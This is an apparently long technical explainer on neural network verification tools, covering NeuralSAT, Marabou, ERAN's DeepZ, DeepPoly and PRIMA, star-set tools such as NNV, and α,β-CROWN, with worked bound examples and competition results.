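In the largest network Duong and colleagues tested, with 62,464 neurons, NeuralSAT's learned clauses involved 16 neurons on average, so a typical clause rules out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations, which is only one in every 65,536. On 60 deliberately hard image-classification problems, NeuralSAT solved 58 when it occasionally restarted the search and kept its clauses, and 38 when it never restarted. Both versions learned clauses, so the comparison measures the benefit of restarting rather than of learning. Duong and colleagues expect restarts to achieve little without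 learned clauses, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

α,β-CROWN, which learned no clauses, solved all 60. Clause learning was therefore not necessary for these problems. In NeuralSAT's defence, the makers of α,β-CROWN had tuned about ten parameters for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT ran with one configuration throughout. Against Marabou the result depended on size. The 2021 version of Marabou scored slightly higher on ACAS Xu and on small digit classifiers, but it could not run the larger image networks at all.

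### Reusing conflicts across queries

NeuralSAT uses its clauses for only one query, but users often run a series of similar queries. For example, to find the largest radius around an image within which a network is robust, they try one radius, then a smaller or larger one, until they narrow down the answer. A verifier normally starts each query from scratch.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends Marabou to reuse conflicts from earlier queries. A conflict is a combination of on and off settings that cannot produce a counterexample. If a combination cannot produce a counterexample for any input within distance 0.05, it cannot do so within 0.025 either, so the conflict carries over to the smaller radius. It does not carry over to a larger radius, which includes new inputs. In general, a query can inherit conflicts from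 an earlier one if its input region and its set of forbidden outputs both lie inside those of the earlier query. Marabou passes the inherited conflicts to a separate logic solver, CaDiCaL, which checks them at every step of the search.

The gains were moderate. When Marabou searched for robustness radii on handwritten digits, with a network of only two layers of 256 neurons, the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds. It found the radius for 185 of the 1,000 digits instead of 160, and most still timed out. The method worked best on 491 queries about a controller for docking spacecraft, where the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. In these queries, Marabou repeatedly cut the input region into smaller pieces and carried the conflicts from each region over to its pieces. A third test looked for small sets of pixels that were enough to determine a traffic-sign classifier's answer, and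 the sets shrank by only about half a percent. Few of the stored conflicts were ever used. In the digit test, Marabou recorded an average of 107 per task, and they cut off a branch or fixed a neuron only about eight times.

### Where the code went

Reluplex had five authors, all at Stanford. *Marabou 2.0* has 17, from Stanford and other institutions, including the Hebrew University, Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde in Scotland, and East China Normal University. At Heriot-Watt, Matthew Daggitt and Ekaterina Komendantskaya worked on Vehicle, a language for stating properties in terms of the application instead of raw network inputs. Vehicle's developers chose Marabou as the default verifier because it accepts a wider range of constraints than more specialised tools. Haoze Wu, first author on *Marabou 2.0*, has since moved from Stanford to Amherst College, where he and Liam Davis worked with Katz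 and Raya Elsaleh in Jerusalem on reusing conflicts.

Marabou did not enter the two most recent competitions. NeuralSAT entered both, finishing second in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and fourth in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. NeuralSAT computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, a software library from the team behind α,β-CROWN.

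## How do ERAN and other tools that track sets of values work?

Marabou and NeuralSAT search for a single input that breaks the property. Other verifiers push the whole input set through the network, layer by layer, and check whether the output set contains a violation. The interval rules from the first section do this with boxes. At ETH Zurich, Martin Vechev, Markus Püschel, Timon Gehr and Gagandeep Singh developed methods that use tighter shapes, and their group collected them in a toolbox, ERAN (ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks). Several control engineering groups built similar tools.

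### Abstract interpretation

The Zurich group works on programming languages and started from abstract interpretation, a theory from the 1970s for proving facts about a program without running it. The set of values a program can produce is usually too large to list, so the analysis replaces it with a simple shape that contains it. Each kind of step in the program has a rule for turning one shape into the next, so that the new shape contains every value the step could produce. As with intervals, the last shape contains every possible output. A violation inside it is inconclusive, because the program may never produce the values in that part of the shape.

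*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied this theory to neural networks. The paper illustrates the choice of shape with four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and a layer whose first output is 2·x1 − x2. The property to prove is that this output is at least −2. It holds, since the lowest value at the four points is −1. But the smallest box around the points also contains (0, 3), where the output is −3, so a box cannot prove the property. A zonotope, a shape whose opposite sides are parallel, can leave out that corner. The zonotope in the example gives a minimum of −2, which is just enough to prove the property. A general polyhedron gives the true minimum of −1, but polyhedra become far too slow with thousands of neurons.

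AI2 mostly used zonotopes. In one test, the input was a handwritten 8 with 84 bright pixels, each of which could independently become brighter. In 64-bit arithmetic, that makes more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images. A single zonotope represents exactly this set, and passing it through the network once proved that the network labels every image 8. The largest networks had 53,000 neurons, and AI2 took minutes on properties that took Reluplex hours. The properties were fairly easy, though, because brightening already bright pixels is a much weaker attack than changing every pixel. The main experiments also used only ten images from each of two data sets.

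### A straight line above the ReLU

AI2 handled a ReLU by cutting the shape in two where the input changes sign, processing both halves and enclosing the results in one new shape. This method was slow and imprecise. The group's next two systems, DeepZ and DeepPoly, replaced it with straight lines that bound the ReLU from above and below.

Take a ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output h. If l ≥ 0, it is always on, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off, so a linear formula describes it exactly in both cases. Only a ReLU with l < 0 < u needs an approximation. Its graph starts at (l, 0), runs flat to the origin and then rises to (u, u). The straight line between the two end points lies above it:

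h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For z ≤ 0, the inequality holds because h = 0 and the right-hand side is not negative, since z ≥ l. For z > 0, the inequality becomes z(u − l) ≤ u(z − l). Cancelling uz leaves −lz ≤ −lu, which holds because −l is positive and z ≤ u.

In the small network from the first section, both sums lie in [−2, 2], so the line is 0.5z + 1:

h1 ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1

h2 ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1

Adding the two cancels x2 and gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, whereas intervals gave y ≤ 4. The new bound is tighter because the limits stay as formulas in x1 and x2 until the end, so opposite effects of the same input can cancel. But 3 is still too high to prove y ≤ 2.5.

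### DeepZ and DeepPoly

DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced, keeps the zonotopes. It writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Different quantities can share a symbol, and in this way a zonotope records that they depend on the same input. Weighted sums are exact. Because the opposite sides of a zonotope are parallel, the line below the ReLU must have the same slope as the line above it. DeepZ uses

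h = λz + μ + με, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

where ε is a new noise symbol for this ReLU. Singh and colleagues prove that this choice gives the smallest area between the two lines. On the small network, λ and μ are both 0.5. The inputs x1 and x2 serve as the first two symbols, and the ReLUs add ε3 and ε4:

y = x1 + 1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4

The range is [−1, 3]. The upper limit is the one from the straight lines. The lower limit of −1 is looser than the interval bound of 0, because the parallel line below the ReLU allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces.

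DeepPoly removes this defect. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) keep the same upper line but choose the lower one separately. Any lower bound h ≥ λz with λ between 0 and 1 is valid. DeepPoly uses whichever of h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z leaves the smaller area, which is h ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l. Their worked example begins with the same two ReLUs as the small network, and DeepPoly bounds the sum of the two by [0, 3].

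Both lower lines are valid, but DeepPoly keeps only one for each neuron to limit the number of bounds. If it kept two for h1 and two for h2, y would have four lower bounds, and each further neuron in the sum would double that number.

To bound a quantity deep in the network, DeepPoly works backwards from the quantity's formula in terms of the previous layer. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line, and repeats this layer by layer until only inputs remain. A classifier's decision depends on the difference between outputs, which DeepPoly can bound in the same way. In the worked example, one output lies in [1, 5.5] and the other in [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, so they are not enough to determine which output is larger. Working backwards from the difference gives a range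 of [1, 4], which proves that the first output is always larger.

A machine learning group that included Huan Zhang published nearly the same relaxation at about the same time, under the name CROWN. The Zurich paper appeared in the proceedings of a programming languages conference and describes the method in terms of abstract domains and transformers, while the CROWN papers describe it in terms of linear bounds on a function. The α,β-CROWN team calls the original CROWN and DeepPoly mathematically equivalent in Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*. The main later change was to optimise the slope of the lower line, which state-of-the-art verifiers now do, according to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026). The α in α,β-CROWN comes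 from this slope parameter.

DeepPoly's extra running time does not always produce better results. ETH Zurich's *ERAN* page compares it with DeepZ on a digit classifier with about 48,000 units. At ε = 0.3, DeepPoly proved 43% of the images robust and DeepZ 37%, but DeepPoly took 88 seconds per image and DeepZ took 17. At ε = 0.2, DeepZ proved one percentage point more of the images robust and was still much faster. Christoph Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) sped up DeepPoly without losing precision by moving it to graphics processors, in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*.

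### Relaxing several neurons together

A better lower line would not have reduced the bound of 3, because that bound uses only upper lines. There is also no better upper line, because any straight line that stays above the ReLU at both ends of [−2, 2] also stays above DeepPoly's upper line over that interval. Computing a tighter bound requires analyzing the two neurons together.

Their input sums are b1 = x1 + x2 and b2 = x1 − x2. Each can take any value in [−2, 2]. Since x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], |b1| + |b2| is at most 2, so the pairs (b1, b2) form a diamond with half the area of the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. A ReLU's output is never larger than the absolute value of its input, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2. This is the joint limit from the previous section, and it proves y ≤ 2.5.

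*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) works with small groups of neurons and approximates the tightest convex shape around each group's joint inputs and outputs. The paper reports proofs for up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, and up to 34% more on networks with the S-shaped tanh activation.

The results on the ERAN page suggest that a network's training matters more for verification than its size. On an ordinarily trained digit classifier with 810 units, PRIMA proved robustness for 428 of the first 1,000 test images at ε = 0.026. Attacks found no counterexample for 820 images, so almost half of these remained undecided after an average of five minutes each. On a classifier with 48,000 units, PRIMA proved robustness for 775 images out of a possible 804, taking 15 seconds each, even at the much larger ε = 0.3. The group had trained that network with DiffAI,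 a method that uses abstract interpretation during training to make the later proof easier.

### From ERAN to MN-BaB

ERAN combines DeepZ, DeepPoly, the GPU version and PRIMA, and replaces AI2 entirely. It is incomplete by default. In its complete mode, it passes its bounds to Gurobi, which represents each undecided ReLU as an on-or-off variable. ERAN checked the first ACAS Xu property this way in an average of 15.5 seconds per network, where Reluplex had needed hours. The difference in hardware cannot explain much of the gap.

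The Zurich group also accounted for rounding errors from early on. DeepZ stores each coefficient as a tiny interval and rounds its ends outwards, so the proof also covers floating-point errors. Singh and colleagues point out in the DeepPoly paper that Reluplex lacks this protection. ERAN loses it whenever it relies on Gurobi.

Mark Niklas Müller, Claudio Ferrari, Robin Staab, Gehr and Vechev developed ERAN's successor, MN-BaB, which adds branch and bound to the multi-neuron relaxations. When the bounds do not settle a query, it splits on a ReLU and bounds both cases. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) gives a short argument that this method is complete. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and DeepPoly's lines are exact. The verifier can then enforce the only remaining constraints, those from the splits, exactly by solving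 a convex optimisation problem.

In the paper's comparison on digits, MN-BaB proved the largest network robust on 19.2% of the images, while ERAN did so on only 0.5%. On two smaller networks, ERAN did slightly better, proving robustness on every image that attacks had failed to break.

MN-BaB finished second in the 2022 competition, but none of the tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 comes from ETH Zurich. By 2024, the ERAN page listed an address for Singh at the University of Illinois, where Zhang now leads the α,β-CROWN team. Other tools still use the ETH group's ideas. Marabou 2.0 uses a DeepPoly-style analysis by default, and MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, includes DeepPoly in its commercial verification library.

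### Star sets

Control engineers were already computing reachable sets, meaning all the states a physical system can reach from a given set of starting states. When engineers began using neural networks as controllers, they needed reachable sets for the networks too. This is harder than analysing a classifier once, because the network's output changes the system's state, the new state becomes the network's next input, and any overestimate in the computed set carries over to the next step.

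The group of Taylor Johnson at Vanderbilt University built its tool, NNV, around a shape that it calls a star set. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as all points of the form

x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, where Pα ≤ q

Here c is a centre, the v's are directions, and the α's determine how far the point lies from the centre in each direction. In a zonotope, each α has its own range. In a star set, the inequalities Pα ≤ q can also constrain several α's jointly, for example by requiring α1 + α2 ≥ 0.

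The small network's input square is a star set with centre (0, 0), one direction along each axis and both α's in [−1, 1]. In NNV's exact mode, each ReLU splits the set into an "on" piece and an "off" piece by adding an inequality to each. When both ReLUs are on, the constraints are α1 + α2 ≥ 0 and α1 − α2 ≥ 0, and y = 2·α1. The pieces are the four cases from the first section, so linear programming finds the true maximum of 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5. As with solvers, the number of pieces can double at every ReLU.

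In return, the exact mode can give the user every counterexample, whereas Marabou would return just one. The α's still refer to the inputs, so the tool can trace a violation back to the inputs that cause it. For the false property y ≤ 1.5, the violating part of the first piece is α1 > 0.75, which corresponds to all inputs with x1 above 0.75 and x2 between −x1 and x1.

The approximate mode gives h its own α instead of cutting the set, and confines h to the triangle formed by DeepPoly's upper line and both lower lines. Linear programming can use both lower lines together without the doubling that DeepPoly avoids, but solving linear programs takes longer than substituting formulas.

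| Method | Range of y in the small network |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | [−1, 3] |
| DeepPoly | [0, 3] |
| Star set, approximate | [0, 3] |
| Two neurons relaxed together | [0, 2] |
| Star sets, exact | [0, 2] |

An exact analysis can prove fewer properties than an approximate one when time is limited. Tumlin and colleagues ran 40 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 15 minutes each. The approximate mode proved 19 properties and averaged less than a second per query. The exact mode proved 17 and timed out on another 17. MathWorks's library, which offers only interval bounds for this type of property, proved none.

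### NNV, n2v, nnenum, CORA and PyRAT

All five of these tools entered the 2026 competition. The table uses their developers' descriptions in Ladner and colleagues.

| Tool | Laboratory | Shapes | Hardware | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | star sets, zonotopes | mostly CPU | MATLAB |
| n2v | Vanderbilt University | star sets, zonotopes, boxes | CPU and GPU | none |
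| nnenum | Stony Brook University | star sets, zonotopes | CPU | none (Gurobi optional) |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | zonotopes | GPU | MATLAB |
| PyRAT | CEA-List, France | zonotopes | CPU and GPU | CEA licence, free for academic research |

NNV accepts the widest range of networks and properties. Its third version, NNV3, from 2026, includes star sets for videos, for networks that operate on graphs such as power grids, and for uncertain weights. Uncertain weights matter when engineers round a network's weights to compress it. When one layer's weights could be off by as much as 8-bit rounding would change them, NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 digits kept their label, while an earlier method proved this for 13. NNV3 can also check fairness. On a census data set, it proved for 87% to 89% of the inputs that changing only a sensitive attribute would not change the prediction. When the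 other attributes could also vary, by up to 0.10, the share fell to between 22% and 27%.

Most of these tests are small. The video test, for example, used ten clips of four frames each. Tumlin and colleagues present the results as demonstrations of feasibility. NNV3 cannot yet handle attention, the central operation in language models.

For networks that are too large for star sets, NNV3 has a probabilistic mode. It trains a simpler model to imitate the network, measures the imitation's error on 9,230 random inputs and enlarges the output set to allow for that error. It then guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set. This may be good enough for random noise, but it is a weak assurance against an attacker, who chooses the input deliberately. In a test on an object detector, the probabilistic mode returned "unsat"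 for three queries within about two minutes each.

The Vanderbilt group's other tool, n2v, reimplements NNV in Python, the language most machine learning researchers use. It first entered the competition in 2026.

Stanley Bak's nnenum is a more specialised tool, a complete verifier for ReLU networks that tries shapes that are quick to compute before slower ones. The 2022 version started with three kinds of zonotope, then used approximate star sets, and split on ReLUs only when these had failed. In 2026, Bak and Doug Wehbe also entered a new tool, Vibecheck, which they built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. It combines zonotopes and star sets with α-CROWN-style bounds.

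Matthias Althoff's group in Munich develops CORA, which can analyse a network alone or as the controller of a moving system, such as a car that has to keep its distance. It can also train networks to be robust, using the same zonotopes. During verification, it repeatedly narrows down the region of the input set that could still contain a counterexample, to avoid spending time on the rest. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP's category for neural network controllers, in which CORA was one of four tools. NNV was not among them, although three of its developers co-wrote the report.

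PyRAT, developed by the French public research institute CEA-List, is the only closed-source tool of the five. Like ERAN, it accounts for floating-point errors, but its developers guarantee this only on CPUs. In 2026 they added support for properties that involve several networks at once. Zonotopes suit this task well because if two networks receive the same input, their outputs share noise symbols, and whatever the outputs have in common cancels when PyRAT computes the difference.

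## How does α,β-CROWN work, and who builds it?

α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2021 and again in 2026, starts from the same straight lines as DeepPoly. Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and three colleagues published their version of the method in 2018 under the name CROWN. CROWN bounds a network's output quickly, but often too loosely to prove anything. α,β-CROWN therefore divides the problem into cases and bounds each case separately. Most of its developers' later work has gone into tightening these bounds without making them slow to compute.

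### The developers

Three papers from 2020 to 2022 describe the core of the tool. Zhang, Kaidi Xu and Shiqi Wang are the first three authors on each paper, and each of them is listed first once. In 2020, Zhang was at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Xu at Northeastern University and Wang at Columbia University. Suman Jana of Columbia and Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA, a co-author of CROWN, also worked on all three papers.

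Zhang later moved to Carnegie Mellon University and then to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where the tool is now based. According to Ladner and colleagues, all nine members of the 2026 team are at Illinois, with Xiangru Zhong as student lead and Zhang as faculty adviser. They also list UCLA, Drexel University, Duke University and RWTH Aachen University as organisations behind the tool, presumably because of other contributors such as Xu, who had moved to Drexel by 2022. Only three of the eight people Kaulen and colleagues list for 2025 were on the 2026 team, but four of the others still worked on the verifier.

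The search procedure, branch and bound, came from elsewhere. In 2018, Rudy Bunel and colleagues at the University of Oxford showed that many existing complete verifiers were versions of this method. That same year, Wang, Jana and others at Columbia built ReluVal and Neurify, which compute bounds by carrying formulas in the input variables through the network. When the bounds are too loose, ReluVal splits the input region, while Neurify splits on ReLUs.

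### Splitting into cases

In branch and bound, the verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem. If this bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU, treats "off" and "on" as separate cases and bounds each one. It keeps splitting the open cases until it has settled all of them or found a counterexample.

On the small network from the first section, the initial bound is y ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. Splitting on the first ReLU gives two cases:

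- If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0, so y ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1, which is at most 2.
- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2, so y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which can still reach 3.

Only the second case needs another split. If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then y = x1 + x2, and if x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then y = 2·x1. Both are at most 2. The three cases together cover every input, and each has an upper bound of 2, so the property holds. Checking every combination of ReLU states would have taken four cases. The reduction is much larger when a few splits settle a case with hundreds of undecided ReLUs.

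The choice of which ReLU to split matters a lot. BaBSR, a rule from Bunel's group, uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. A later Oxford rule, filtered smart branching, takes the most promising candidates and computes the bounds they would actually give.

A verifier can also split the input region, which works better for controllers with a few inputs than for image classifiers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, describes how α,β-CROWN cuts a box of inputs into smaller and smaller boxes, processing tens of thousands of them at once.

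### α: tuning the slopes

Like DeepPoly, the original CROWN sets the slope α of each lower line h ≥ αz by a simple rule. In *Fast and Complete* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues instead search for the values of α that give the best bound. This version became known as α-CROWN.

Suppose we want to prove y ≥ x1 on the small network. With slopes α1 and α2 for the two ReLUs, the lower lines give

y − x1 ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2

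The smallest value of the right-hand side for inputs in [−1, 1] is

−|α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|

The bound is −1 if both slopes are 0, as under DeepPoly's rule, or if both are 1. But if both are 0.5, x1 and x2 drop out and the bound is exactly 0, which proves the property.

The verifier finds good slopes by gradient ascent, much as engineers train a network. It computes how the bound changes with each slope, then moves all the slopes a little in the direction that improves the bound. When the slope starts at 0 and increases by 0.1 per step, the bound rises from −1 to −0.8, then to −0.6, and reaches 0 after five steps. On real networks, the search may not find the best slopes, but the result is still sound because every choice between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. Xu and colleagues took 100 steps for the initial bound and at most 10 for each later batch of cases.

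Tuned slopes can give tighter bounds than linear programming. A linear program uses limits l and u on the input of every ReLU, and these are fixed in advance. In α-CROWN, the slopes in early layers also affect the limits in later layers, and tighter limits bring the lines in those layers closer to the ReLU. Gradient ascent can therefore improve the limits and the final bound together.

The gradients come from auto_LiRPA, a software library that Xu, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues presented in 2020. It derives the bounds from a network's structure, so developers don't have to work out new formulas by hand for every architecture.

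Tuning can cause a split to make the bound worse, because the verifier searches for new slopes each time and may settle on poorer ones. Ren, Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens in α,β-CROWN in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026). The bound got worse in at most 0.3% of the steps from a case to its subcases on four of five networks, and in 3.4% on the fifth. Since most splits help, Ren and colleagues split several ReLUs at a time and skipped the cases in between, which reduced the average time by 17% to 30%.

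### β: using the condition of each case

When α-CROWN splits on a ReLU, it replaces the ReLU with the correct linear formula for each case but does not use the condition that defines the case. For example, if h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and both inputs are in [−1, 1], then in the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0, h1 is 0 and h1 + x1 + x2 reduces to x1 + x2. α-CROWN gives this an upper bound of 2, the maximum over all inputs, even though the condition means it is at most 0.

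A linear program can include the condition as one more constraint. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include it in bound propagation. In this case −(x1 + x2) is never negative, so adding any non-negative multiple β of it can only increase the expression. The result is still a valid upper bound:

h1 + x1 + x2 ≤ (x1 + x2) − β(x1 + x2) = (1 − β)(x1 + x2)

The right-hand side is at most 2·|1 − β|. With β = 0 the bound is 2, as before, and with β = 1 it is 0, the exact answer. β is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way in optimisation to turn a constraint into an extra term. The verifier has one β for each split and tunes them together with the slopes by gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues proved that, if the inner limits are held fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as linear programming.

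The multipliers also make the method complete. Xu and colleagues give an example in which α-CROWN alone can never finish. Two ReLUs receive the same input x from [−1, 1], and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. The property to prove is that the output is never negative. Splitting on both ReLUs gives four cases, two of which are contradictory because one ReLU is on while the other is off. Bound propagation doesn't account for the contradiction and computes a lower bound of −1 for these two cases, with no ReLU left to split. α-CROWN needed linear programming to rule them out. With a multiplier of 1, the bound in both cases is 0, which proves the property.

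### Why this suits graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it can perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and the cases in a search differ only in the numbers being multiplied, so the verifier can compute bounds for hundreds or thousands of cases together. The simplex method for linear programming suits GPUs poorly because each step depends on the result of the previous one, and different cases soon need different steps.

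Xu and colleagues found that tuning the slopes, which tightens the bounds, sped up their verifier more than processing cases in batches on a GPU. They compared it with BaBSR's original implementation, which uses linear programming, on three image classifiers with between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs. With GPU batches but no tuned slopes, their verifier was slightly slower than BaBSR, because the bounds were too loose for the extra cases to help. With tuned slopes but no batches, it was 2 to 10 times faster than BaBSR, and with both it was 4.5 to 44 times faster.

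Wang and colleagues then compared β-CROWN with earlier methods on 100 problems for each of the same three networks, with a limit of one hour per problem. The table gives the average time in seconds, followed by the share of problems that timed out.

| Method | Base (3,172 ReLUs) | Wide (6,244 ReLUs) | Deep (3,756 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, BaBSR rule | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
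| α-CROWN | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| Oxford's GPU method, filtered smart branching | 309 (7%) | 166 (4%) | 10.5 (0%) |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR rule | 226 (6%) | 118 (3%) | 6.1 (0%) |
| β-CROWN, filtered smart branching | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

On the Base network, the best version of β-CROWN examined about 200 times as many cases as the linear programming method in a twentieth of the time. Wang and colleagues took the other methods' times from those methods' developers, so some of the difference may come from hardware. Part of the result in the last row comes from the Oxford group's splitting rule, which nearly halved β-CROWN's time on that network.

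Computing many quick bounds can also verify more images than computing a few tighter ones. On a digit classifier trained to resist attacks, CROWN without branching proved 1% of the images robust. PRIMA, the Zurich group's multi-neuron method, proved 44.5%. A method based on semidefinite programming, which gives tighter bounds than linear programming but needs much more computation, proved 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN proved 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds. No verifier could exceed 76.5%, because attacks succeeded on the remaining images.

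### Cutting planes

In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) noticed that leading verifiers timed out on some problems that a general-purpose solver for mixed integer programming (MIP) finished fairly quickly, sometimes without any branching. A MIP solver represents each undecided ReLU by a variable z that is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Much of its strength comes from cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that hold for the real network but exclude some of the impossible values that the straight-line bounds allow.

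The inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 is a cutting plane for the small network. At the input (1, 0), the upper lines allow h1 and h2 to be 1.5 each, which gives y = 3. The inequality excludes this combination. The verifier can add it to the bound with a multiplier, just as it adds the condition of a case:

y ≤ h1 + h2 + β(2 − h1 − h2)

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5 without a single split.

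Zhang and colleagues' method, GCP-CROWN, accepts any linear inequality of this kind, including ones that combine neurons from different layers with the on-off variables. It gets these inequalities from an ordinary MIP solver with branching switched off. The solver looks for cutting planes on the CPU while the GPU works through the cases.

GCP-CROWN solved all 300 problems in *oval20*, the 2020 competition's set for the Base, Wide and Deep networks, in an average of under five seconds each. β-CROWN had timed out on five of them. On a harder set from 2021, GCP-CROWN proved twice as many properties as that year's winner, an earlier version of the team's α,β-CROWN.

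### GenBaB, BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify

Wang and colleagues had limited β-CROWN to ReLUs, which are linear on either side of zero. GenBaB extends branch and bound to other functions, such as S-shaped activations. The verifier can split such a function's input range in two and fit closer lines to each part. Each part is still curved, however many times the range is split, so completeness is harder to guarantee than with ReLUs.

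BICCOS derives cutting planes from cases that the search has already settled, an idea similar to NeuralSAT's learned clauses. The clause "neuron 1 is off or neuron 5 is on", for example, becomes z1 ≤ z5 when written with the on-off variables. Cuts like these can't improve the first bound, because the search has to settle some cases first. Shmuel and Katz mention this limitation as one reason for computing multi-neuron bounds before branching.

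The team added Clip-and-Verify in 2025. It removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and then recomputes the inner limits for what is left. On the small network, the first bound was y ≤ x1 + 2, so an input with y > 2.5 must have x1 > 0.5. The verifier can discard the rest of the input square. In the remaining strip, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie in [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2], and the new upper lines give

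y ≤ 0.8(x1 + x2 + 0.5) + 0.8(x1 − x2 + 0.5) = 1.6·x1 + 0.8

This is at most 2.4, so the property holds, again without a split. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the team says the method cut problem size and running time by more than 50% on Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system settles into a stable state. This is the developers' own figure, for a type of problem that suits the method.

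### Memory, depth and configuration

GPU memory restricts the number of open cases and the size of the network. Xu and colleagues could keep only 12,000 cases open before they had to switch to linear programming. Tuning the slopes also takes memory. If every inner neuron had its own set of slopes for computing its limits, the number of slopes would grow with the square of the number of neurons, so Wang and colleagues made neurons in the same layer share them. Larger networks can exceed the memory of a single GPU, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried using two.

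In 2021, Wang and colleagues said that all branch-and-bound verifiers were far from handling networks at the scale of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. By 2026, α,β-CROWN was competing on every benchmark in the competition, including the one whose network has 138 million parameters. But size alone is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty, because a small enough input region can leave most of the ReLUs in a large network already fixed as active or inactive.

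Deep networks also remain difficult. Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on digit classifiers of different depths. With the narrower layers, the share of images neither proved robust nor successfully attacked rose from 14% for five layers to 20% for eight. With layers twice as wide, it rose from 13% to 18%. Branching, which splits the problem into cases, reduces the error, but each split can double the number of cases.

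α,β-CROWN is also less uniform than its name suggests. Bak and colleagues describe how the 2021 version used a MIP solver to tighten the limits on as many inner neurons as time allowed, and left the rest to α-CROWN. On some small digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues gave the solver 80% of the time budget before branching even began. This would be a waste on a network too large for the solver. Users therefore have to choose between several strategies, and the developers' tuning for each competition benchmark gives them an advantage that a newcomer with an unfamiliar network doesn't have.

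α,β-CROWN's code is public, but it uses Gurobi as its MIP solver. According to Ladner and colleagues, some of the competition's benchmarks still require a Gurobi licence.

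## How is the annual competition run?

Dozens of papers on neural network verification appear every year, and many introduce a new benchmark along with a new method. Researchers may have tuned their own method to that benchmark more carefully than they tuned the rival methods, so readers can't easily tell which tool is better. Brix and colleagues give this as a main reason for holding VNN-COMP, in which the organisers run all the tools themselves, on the same problems and on machines that cost the same to rent.

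According to the 2025 VNN-COMP website, the organisers modelled the format on two earlier contests, ARCH-COMP for controlled physical systems and SV-COMP for ordinary software. They also hoped that a common query language, VNN-LIB, would help their field as SMT-LIB had helped SMT solvers.

### The older contests

The SAT Competition tests solvers for purely logical formulas, with no arithmetic. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allows each solver in the 2026 Main Track up to 5,000 seconds per problem on 300 to 600 problems. Solvers are ranked by total running time, with each unsolved problem counted as twice the limit. Every team must also submit 20 problems that no previous competition has used. SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* requires at least ten of these to take the solver MiniSat more than a minute but the team's own solver less than an hour.

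SMT-COMP has compared SMT solvers since 2005. Clark Barrett, who co-authored Reluplex, co-wrote the report on the first competition and still helps to maintain SMT-LIB's library of problems. According to *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026), the organisers take problems from this library, discard those that every solver has previously solved in under a second, and select randomly from the rest. They then scramble the text slightly so that solvers cannot recognise problems from earlier runs.

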